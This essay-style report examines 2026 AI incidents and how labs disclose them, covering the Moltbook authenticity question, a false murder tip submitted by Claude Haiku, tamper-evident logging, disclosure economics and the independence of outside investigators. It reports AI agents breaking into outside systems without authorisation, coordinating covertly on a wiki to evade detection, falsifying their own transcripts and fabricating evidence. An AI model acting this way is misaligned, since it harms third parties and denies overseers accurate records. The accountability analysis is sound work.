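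Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents from people by the timing of their posts. Agents on Moltbook typically woke on a schedule, every four hours or more, and decided whether to post, whereas a person can order a post at any time. For each account, Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts (a measure of how much they vary) by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but scores above 1.

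Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. Li also traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. A person can schedule posts at regular intervals, and an agent may post irregularly because its computer is unreliable. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Accounts with irregular timing tended to return first, which suggests that their owners were paying attention, but not that the owners wrote the posts. Other research on the site has the same difficulty. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a later study of Moltbook posts, acknowledges that it did not check whether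 every account was non-human.

After Moltbook, people had fair reason to doubt stories about agents conspiring on message boards, but the later stories about OpenAI's agents were true. Someone who saw only screenshots would have had trouble telling the German wiki from Moltbook. The important difference was the evidence beyond the posts, above all the visits from OpenAI's network and the company's confirmation.

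Other well-documented fakes about AI misbehaviour, such as doctored screenshots of chatbot conversations, are hard to find. There may be few of them, or nobody may have searched systematically. Fakes could most easily get into collections of users' posts, such as the one the Center for Long-Term Resilience gathered from X. None of the major incidents that labs disclosed in 2026 appears to have been invented.

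### Wrong dates in an incident database

Simple errors can also make a true incident harder to believe. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and publishes machine-written summaries of them. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dates the wiki episode to spring 2024. A second entry on the episode, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, dates its start to May 2023. The agents made their edits between May and July 2026. The Reuters headline gave the date only as "this spring", so the software may have filled in the year incorrectly.

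Anyone who uses the monitor to count incidents by year could count this one twice, both times in the wrong year. A reader who trusted the May 2023 date would have good reason to dismiss the story, because hardly anyone would believe that the models of that time could run such an operation. A critic who believed the date might accuse OpenAI of hiding the episode for three years.

The OECD labels both summaries "AI generated" and warns readers not to report them as its official views. This is honest, but it leaves readers to check the summaries themselves. They can do that easily here because the wiki's edit history shows when the agents were there. An error about an incident that left no public trace would be much harder to correct, and other databases or chatbots might copy it before anyone did.

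### The murder tip that Claude invented

In July 2026 an AI model fabricated evidence in a murder case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings, and claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit sending forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

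Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the automated process behind it. It told the police on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police then announced the incident before Anthropic could publish its own report, planned for that Friday. The site had marked the tip as spam, so no homicide detective saw it. Anthropic wrote that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", while the police called the delay "unacceptable".

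This disclosure is easier to believe than most because the police found the submission in their own tip records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Hardly anyone except the sender and the site's operators could have known about the submission, so Anthropic's ability to point to it is good evidence that it came from Anthropic's test. A person could have typed the same words, though, so only Anthropic's logs, not the police records, can establish that a model wrote them.

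Anthropic also reported that one of its models had submitted forms to another government website when it should have stopped before sending them. The company said it had notified each agency involved, but it did not name that website publicly, so journalists can't check the report with its operators.

The police did not explain why the tip went to spam. If the site filters out vague messages from strangers, it could also lose a tip from a nervous witness. Invented tips would then harm real ones even if no detective believed the invented ones.

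### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help a guilty person who had no part in making them. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend. As the Brennan Center explains their theory, when people learn how realistic fakes have become, they more readily believe someone who falsely claims that genuine evidence is fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two experiments some watched a video instead. In four of the experiments, participants then either saw no response from the politician or read a statement, written by the researchers, claiming that the story was false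 and misleading or that the video was a deepfake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The table shows how much each statement raised support compared with no response. Effects are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is a fifth of the typical spread in participants' ratings.

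| What the politician's statement relied on | Scandal reported in text | Scandal shown on video |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about what is true | 0.17 | No clear effect in either experiment |
| Hostility to opponents | 0.21 | No clear effect in 2021, 0.14 in 2022 |

A short denial has a fairly large effect when the scandal is reported in text. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of participants who read only the report of the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read a false denial. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable towards the politician.

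It is less clear that the statements worked by making people doubt the scandal. Most of the experiments found no clear effect on belief. The last one asked more precisely whether the politician had made the remark, and the share who thought so fell from 44 per cent to about 35 per cent. General trust in the media did not change. Calling the scandal fake also won more support than apologising or staying silent, which gives dishonest politicians an incentive to lie. But a fact-check eliminated the gain in support in one experiment.

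These results give labs some reason to falsely deny true reports, because most of the evidence about AI incidents is text, such as logs, transcripts and message boards, and false denials weakened that kind of evidence. But a lab's customers are not voters, and a regulator or a victim with its own logs should be harder to mislead than a survey participant. The result for video may also be out of date, because participants saw those clips in 2021 and 2022, when convincing fake video was much harder to make.

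Nobody seems to have shown that an AI lab has benefited from the liar's dividend. In the German wiki case, OpenAI could plausibly have denied that the agents were its own, since anyone could have typed their usernames, but it confirmed that they were. A lab might still benefit from public doubt without lying. People who dismissed the Hugging Face breach as a stunt had less reason to ask OpenAI about its security failures. Whether this affected OpenAI is unknown.

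An honest company can struggle to be believed when it denies a fabricated report. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, was the first to deny the delivery hoax, although the hoaxer had not named his company. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) quotes a DoorDash executive defending that decision. Xu was telling the truth, but a guilty executive would probably have said much the same. Schiff and colleagues suspect that people who rebut real deepfakes may get no "truth-teller's dividend". A lab accused on the basis of a forged transcript could publish its own logs, but readers would need a reason to trust them.

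### What makes a log hard to fake

A log is usually a file, and whoever controls the computer that stores it can often edit it. Several kinds of evidence make it harder to forge a log without being detected.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that two parties keep separately | An event both could observe took place, unless they colluded | What happened out of one party's sight, or why |
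| Server records | A request reached the machine from a certain address at a certain time, if the owner has not altered them | Who or what composed the request |
| A copy in an independent web archive | What a public page contained when the archive saved it | Who wrote the page, or what it contained between saves |
| A cryptographic timestamp | A file existed in exactly this form by a certain time | The contents are true or complete |
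| A digital signature | Someone with the secret key signed exactly this text | The text is true, or the signer was the key's rightful owner |

Separate logs are the most useful of these in practice, and they have to be recorded independently from the start. Hugging Face recorded the break-in on its own systems before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so its log was a second piece of evidence. If a lab sends one file to five newspapers, all five copies still come from a single source.

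An archive can show whether a post existed, but not whether a person or an AI wrote it. A complete archive of Moltbook would have shown that some of the viral screenshots depicted posts that never existed. It would also have included Karpathy's favourite post, with no sign that a person had written it.

A cryptographic timestamp depends on a hash, a file fingerprint like those in threat reports. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. A lab can send the hash to an outside service, which records when it arrived. The lab can keep the file itself private, because nobody can practically reconstruct a long log from its hash.

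Suppose Alder, the invented lab whose agent deleted backups, had recorded a hash of its logs in this way every night. In May, a reviewer could ask for the logs from 3 March and compute the hash again. A match would show that nobody had changed them since that night. If a night's logs were missing, the reviewer would find a recorded hash with no file to match it. Alder could not, then, delete the February logs that showed the other two deletions without the reviewer being able to tell.

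However, the method does not prevent Alder from tampering with the log before computing the hash. Alder could leave out an embarrassing action, or prepare two versions of the log, timestamp both, and later produce whichever suited it. An outside service can prevent the second trick by accepting only one hash a night, but it cannot detect omissions.

Digital signatures show who vouches for a text. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This can help with leaks, because many companies' mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages. If a leaked email still carries a valid signature, the company will have trouble claiming that somebody invented it, though the employee who wrote it may have been wrong or lying. A signature is also reliable only if the key has been kept secret. Moltbook used access credentials rather than signatures,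 but it had a similar weakness, since anyone who obtained an agent's credentials could post as that agent.

None of these methods helps much if the log is already false when someone secures it. Agents can falsify it themselves, as some of OpenAI's did in the transcripts of the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had timestamped those transcripts at the end of each run, it would have certified the falsified versions. A lab can reduce this risk by copying each action, as it happens, to a machine the agents cannot reach.

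## What does a lab gain or lose by publicising an incident or keeping it quiet?

A secure log helps the public only if the lab decides to show it. The events of 2026 suggest that labs often decide based on who else knows about the incident. The evidence is weaker for the broader charges that labs publicise incidents to get laws that suit them and that they conceal incidents as a matter of policy.

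### What a lab can gain

In *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (Associated Press, 27 September 2026), Garance Burke examined why the heads of the two labs were warning that their models were dangerous and needed regulation. She suggested that they stood to gain political influence before the midterm elections and money from share listings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told her that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors.

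Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Neither reply rules out the motives Burke described, since a company can hold a view for years and also profit from it. But because the pause delays products, it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech.

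Burke wrote mainly about warnings rather than disclosures. A lab can warn that AI might one day escape human control without admitting fault, but if it reports that its agents broke into a company last week, it admits fault and tells the victim whom to sue. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that the industry is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than hacking incidents, military uses or the environmental effects of data centres.

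In *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, the technology writer Bode argues that executives benefit from stories about rogue agents because they make the software look more capable than it is, justify the companies' valuations, frighten lawmakers and shift blame from people to machines. OpenAI's boastful announcement of the Hugging Face breach supports the first point, though a benchmark result would have shown off the same ability more safely. The desire to shift blame helps explain how a lab might describe an incident it has to disclose, but not why it would disclose one it could hide.

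A lab may also want to look careful. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) In the same filing, Anthropic said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. Wang and Soni also note that it released a new model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself. A reputation for caution is probably worth something to Anthropic, but the company has not shown how much.

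The best-documented reason for a lab to disclose an incident is that someone else is about to disclose it. The Philadelphia police announced the false murder tip before Anthropic could publish its report, and OpenAI acknowledged the RubyGems intrusion only after third parties had made it public. A lab that discloses an incident first can choose the wording and get some credit for honesty.

Anthropic had a further reason to speak early. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. A prospectus has to tell investors about important risks, so the break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July would probably have become public within months anyway.

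### What it can lose

Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published on 26 October, is a useful guide to what a lab fears. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The length proves little, because lawyers have good reason to list every possible risk in case an investor sues over an omission. Some of the specific warnings are more informative.

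One risk of disclosure is legal liability. Anthropic warned that people could sue it over harm its models cause. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that "no single insurer", and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident. A disclosure can give a plaintiff evidence. This may be why OpenAI's legal advisers were, according to Reuters' sources, among those who resisted a wider search for incidents, although OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

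Losing customers is another worry. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, while the company has committed to enormous computing bills. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes says an agent's failure could hurt investors through lost trust among business customers, lawsuits, regulation, security costs and slower deployment.

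Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* ("Anthropic is listing on the stock exchange and warns investors") relays a Politico report on the warning. The warning concerns the company's opinions, but a lab already in dispute with a government has more reason to avoid giving that government evidence of a break-in.

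Rivals can use a disclosure against the lab that makes it. Anthropic did something like this in July when it listed how its own incidents differed from OpenAI's. But an incident at one lab can also hurt the others. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any lab could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and bring sweeping regulation. Each lab therefore has some reason to want its rivals to keep their incidents quiet.

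The effect of a share listing is harder to judge. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research said investors had reason to ask whether "model misbehavior" would stop the labs from growing. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had since signalled that it would not go ahead as safety risks mounted.

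Anthropic did go ahead with its share sale, and Mills reports that its prospectus described how four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but sold them at $83, and they closed 17 per cent higher on their first day, 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A lab can evidently disclose break-ins by its models and still complete one of the largest share sales on record. But the break-ins may still have lowered the price. Nobody knows what investors would have paid without them, and Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly thirteenfold in a year.

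In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in order to sound like a normal company. If thezvi is right, Anthropic did not expect fear to attract investors, since we would otherwise expect it to have played up the danger. Mills calls the prospectus "unusually candid". Both judgements may be fair, because Anthropic can admit more than other companies do and still less than it says elsewhere.

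### When silence looks bad

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a company may gain nothing by withholding bad news if everyone knows it has something to report.

Suppose a lab checks how its agents behaved and scores the outcome from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every score equally likely. The lab can publish the score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If no lab published, investors would value a silent lab at the average, 0.5. Every lab above 0.5 would then publish to get a better valuation. The labs still silent would have scores between 0 and 0.5, so investors would value them at 0.25. Labs above 0.25 would then publish too, which would lower the average again. This continues until every lab publishes except one with a score of 0, which would get the same valuation either way.

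Some companies keep bad news to themselves. Ronald Dye explained in 1985 that they can do this because outsiders often can't tell whether a company has any news, so a company that is hiding something looks the same as one that knows nothing.

To see how much a lab can hide, let p be the probability that it knows its outcome, and suppose it hides any outcome below a threshold t. Investors then meet two kinds of silent lab. With probability 1 − p, a lab knows nothing, and its outcome is 1/2 on average. With probability p × t, a lab knows of an outcome below t and hides it, and these outcomes average t/2. Investors therefore value silence at the weighted average:

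V = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + (p × t) × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A lab whose outcome is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent. If silence paid better, the lab would hide slightly better outcomes too, and the threshold would be higher. So V equals t. Putting t in place of V and multiplying out gives

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

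| Chance that the lab knows its outcome (p) | It hides outcomes below (t) | Share of silent labs that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Because every outcome is equally likely, t is also the share of findings that a lab hides. If outsiders think there is a 50 per cent chance that the lab knows its outcome, it can hide 41 per cent of what it finds. If they are almost certain that it knows, it can hide only 9 per cent. Silence also becomes more suspicious as that chance rises, because a silent lab is less likely to be ignorant of its outcome. Readers should therefore find silence less reassuring as labs get better at monitoring their agents.

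Few outsiders had any reason to think that labs' tests were breaking into other companies until OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins before the end of the month, and Meta and Google later reported incidents. Dye's theory could explain this sequence, since each disclosure made outsiders think it more likely that the other labs had news too. But OpenAI's announcement may also simply have prompted the other labs to search their logs.

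### The chance that someone else finds out

Now suppose that outsiders discover a hidden outcome with probability q, and that the lab then suffers a penalty F, such as a fine or a loss of trust, on top of the bad outcome itself. A silent lab with outcome x gets V if nobody finds out and x − F if somebody does. It should publish if

x ≥ (1 − q) × V + q × (x − F)

which rearranges to

x ≥ V − qF ÷ (1 − q)

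If investors value silence the same as before, the threshold therefore falls by qF ÷ (1 − q). For a lab with p = 0.5 and a penalty (F) of 0.3, a 20 per cent chance of discovery (q = 0.2) lowers the threshold by 0.075, from 0.41 to 0.34. A 50 per cent chance lowers it by 0.3, to 0.11.

In practice, investors would value silent labs more highly if labs hid fewer bad outcomes, and that would tempt some labs to hide them again. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent and only labs with something to hide risk exposure, the threshold settles at about 0.35 instead of 0.34.

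These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that a small chance of discovery barely reduces the incentive to hide an incident, and that hiding it is pointless when discovery is nearly certain. OpenAI's conduct fits this. It quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, which the victim had already made public, but apparently kept quiet for weeks about the German wiki, which hardly anyone visited.

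Anthropic's first three break-ins fit the theory less well, because Anthropic disclosed them even though the victims it had contacted had noticed nothing. The coming prospectus may have made eventual exposure likely, or Anthropic's staff may have thought that the victims deserved to know. There are too few cases to tell how well the theory describes AI labs.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory's most serious flaw is that it gives each outcome the same value for everyone. An incident at an AI lab may impress investors while alarming regulators. An attack by 700 cooperating agents is evidence of both great ability and poor control, and a lab cannot publish it to only one audience. If the lab cares more about investors, it may publish its most dramatic incidents and hide the dull ones. The theory would then be wrong about which incidents stay hidden. OpenAI's report of a model that made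 up earnings figures is some evidence against this possibility, because that incident was dull and embarrassing.

A lab can also publish an account that is accurate but incomplete, as OpenAI did when it first announced the Hugging Face breach. In the theory, a lab can only publish the whole truth or say nothing.

A lab decides how many of its logs to read, whereas the theory assumes that ignorance is a matter of luck. Penalising a lab only for incidents it knew about therefore gives it a reason to read fewer logs.

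People within a lab want different things. A researcher who cannot get permission to publish may talk to a reporter, so trying to keep an incident quiet can raise the chance that it becomes public.

### What listed companies tell investors

The largest test of what companies reveal about AI incidents is *Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 preprint by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI involved. Two AI models sorted the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into 24 types of risk. One of the models agreed closely with a human who coded samples of the incidents and passages.

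The researchers had filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents. For each one, they checked whether the company had already warned investors about that type of risk when the incident began, and whether it warned of the risk or reported the incident itself afterwards.

| | Company had already warned of this type of risk | Company had not warned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Warned of it or reported the incident afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
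| Did neither afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half of the cases, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents themselves, or 1.7 per cent. Even when they had warned of a risk, they seldom said afterwards that it had happened. In 746 of the 845 cases with a prior warning, the company left the warning unchanged in its next filing or reworded it without adding anything about that risk.

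Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies mention a harm when it may cost them money. A person injured by a self-driving car can sue, whereas nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate. This fits the theory's broad idea that companies speak when staying silent would hurt them. Companies also cover more than they used to. The share of incidents whose risk type they never mentioned fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026.

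The 1.7 per cent counts only incidents that a company reported in an SEC filing, so a company that wrote a frank blog post but filed nothing would count as not having reported. The databases depend on media coverage, so the study cannot measure how many incidents companies kept secret. Leaving a risk out of a filing is also not necessarily illegal. Companies have to mention only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading image in Google's search results hardly matters to a company as large as Alphabet.

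The study has other limits that make companies look more open than they are. It could count a general sentence about AI errors as a warning of a particular failure. It also leaves out private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, complained that the leading labs, being private, revealed less than listed companies. The preprint suggests that a listing alone may not make a lab report particular incidents. Anthropic did better than most in its prospectus. It described the four break-ins and, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, repeated the company's account of the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the repetition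 is a modest extra reason to believe the campaign took place.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, alleges this of the AI industry in the opening letter of The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. He writes that a "meaningful fraction" of AI safety work now aims to stoke fear to win favourable rules, and that labs with closed models are lobbying hard to restrict open ones. Rolfes told Burke that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason.

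Labs want to shape the rules. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, told Burke that labs were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, and were not asking for more oversight from the agency. One lab has also used an incident in lobbying. Anthropic's Logan Graham cited the Chinese espionage campaign while testifying in favour of chip restrictions.

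The incidents of 2026 offer much weaker support for the charge. Ng himself points out that the Hugging Face breach reflected badly on closed models and well on an open one, so publicising it would have been a very poor way to make lawmakers fear open models. OpenAI also said nothing about the wiki while lawmakers were asking about its agents, although another alarming story might have strengthened the case for regulation.

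If the labs were trying to capture the federal government with talk of danger, they had made little progress by the time Burke wrote. President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and shown little interest in regulating AI. Rolfes's argument about a moat is also partly a forecast, since he described it as "where I see this heading". To support it, he would need to show that safety rules or deals had shut out smaller companies.

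Anthropic's warning to investors that regulation might hurt it is weak evidence either way. A company preparing a prospectus will list almost any regulation as a risk, and it can welcome the rules it proposes while worrying about others.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads an AI safety group, has the opposite worry from Ng's. He told Burke that the labs' talk of danger was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's desire for action. He and Ng could both be right if the labs want rules that burden their competitors more than themselves. But both are describing the labs' warnings rather than their disclosures of incidents. Apart from Graham's testimony, there is little evidence that a lab has used an incident to get a particular law, and even that testimony does not show that Anthropic disclosed the campaign for this reason.

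### The charge of systematic concealment

Anthropic's July report and OpenAI's six reports are evidence that neither company simply conceals its incidents. But neither has published a full count, so readers cannot tell how many incidents remain undisclosed.

The best evidence of deliberate silence is that OpenAI did not mention the wiki even when a congressman asked about unauthorised internet access. The RubyGems case also suggests deliberate silence, although it is not clear when OpenAI learned of that intrusion. These cases show that OpenAI chose what to reveal and when. They come from one company in one summer, so they don't establish that every lab behaves this way, or that OpenAI always does.

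Better evidence may come from Anthropic now that investors can trade its shares. Anews reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei wrote that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He also promised to take as long as necessary to make its models safe. Thezvi reads the prospectus as less firm, because in it Anthropic commits to admitting outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The listing has also increased the pressure on OpenAI to move quickly, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

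Anthropic had no public share price to protect when it disclosed its break-ins in July. It now has one, which could fall within minutes of a bad report. If the company keeps disclosing serious incidents that outsiders haven't noticed, that will be much stronger evidence that it isn't hiding incidents than Amodei's promise.

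## How independent are the outside investigators?

An outsider with full access to a lab's records could check whether the lab was hiding incidents, instead of guessing from its behaviour after a share listing. No outsider is known to have had that access. The investigators who came closest in 2026 seem to have reached their own conclusions, but the labs controlled their access and influenced what they published.

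Outside investigators worked under three main arrangements. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture to supply embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a lab with nearly as much access as an employee. The UK AI Security Institute tested the labs' models for the British government.

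| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | OpenAI, by invitation | Anthropic, by contract | The labs, voluntarily, for unreleased models and safeguards |
| Who pays | METR, apart from free use of OpenAI's models | Anthropic | The British government |
| What investigators can see | Records that OpenAI supplied | In principle, about as much as an employee | All the logs of its own tests, but only what a lab shares of the lab's work |
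| Who approves publication | The researchers, after OpenAI has removed what it considers confidential | Not settled when Anthropic announced the deal | The institute, for its own tests |

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, arrived on the evening of 29 July with seven agreed questions. They raised doubts about the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two days from 5 August and two more from 15 August. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

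The extra visits improved the report a good deal. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, including some from the first set, using a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

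The researchers also checked for missing transcripts by picking 100 messages from the board at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. It is a good check, although OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board.

The team also couldn't run the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so they couldn't replay the incident under changed conditions the way Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company had investigated. OpenAI itself had added one of the seven questions, on whether the design of the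 hacking exercise contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, but its answer was the most likely of the seven to help OpenAI.

Just before the first visit, METR had described a much larger investigation. According to The Decoder, METR thought it could take weeks or months to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes dealt with the cause. In six days, investigators could learn a great deal about what the agents did, but not why training had produced agents that would do it.

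The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which created a conflict of interest because the same model made up about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Its summaries tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they described. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers caught that error. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have. Using a rival company's model would have avoided the conflict, though OpenAI would presumably have objected to sending it the transcripts.

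METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. This is unlikely to have made METR much more favourable to OpenAI, because METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC (2026), and could have covered the cost with less than 1 per cent of that. METR depended far more on OpenAI's permission to enter the building.

### Who edited the report

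OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The team's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning traces. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They wrote at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One of the noted cuts concerns how the research model was trained and used, which anyone looking for the cause would want to know.

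Reuters reported in October that OpenAI had also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* ("Control instead of safety"). In August, Wijk and colleagues had said that OpenAI gave feedback and they made the edits themselves. If so, they would have been able to refuse OpenAI's suggestions, but in both accounts OpenAI influenced how the report read.

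The researchers maintain that their main conclusions survived. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that it removes confidential details and leaves findings to the evaluators. Nobody who has seen both drafts seems to have publicly contradicted the researchers, but readers who cannot compare the drafts have to take this on trust. Changes in emphasis would also matter, since misplaced emphasis was Klonick's main complaint about OpenAI's own announcement of the breach.

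In a footnote in the report, METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that a report on a serious incident might discourage labs from inviting investigators again. It admitted that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive claims. The admission is credible because it makes METR look less independent. It also suggests that an evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still be under pressure, because it wants to be invited back.

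### Accenture and the open letter

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) followed on 18 September, announcing that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. The evaluators would be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about their release, and talk to employees. In principle, this access would let them find incidents that the lab had missed or chosen not to mention, which METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow.

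On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter demanding that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The signatories, who later numbered more than 200, included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories wanted evaluators that no AI lab owned or governed, that had no other significant business with the labs, and whose pay did not depend on what they found.

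Accenture has trouble meeting the requirement about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose money if it reported something that frightened companies away from Claude, even if Anthropic never complained about a finding.

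The letter's rule on pay is easier to meet formally than in practice. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and nothing suggests that the fee depends on the results. But an evaluator that wants its contract renewed may still worry about them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, expressed the auditor's concern to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Accenture has a lot to lose, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

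Anthropic acknowledges much of this. When it announced the deal, it said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It said it was paying Accenture because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared pool. It was also talking to METR and other non-profits about pilots that the non-profits would fund themselves.

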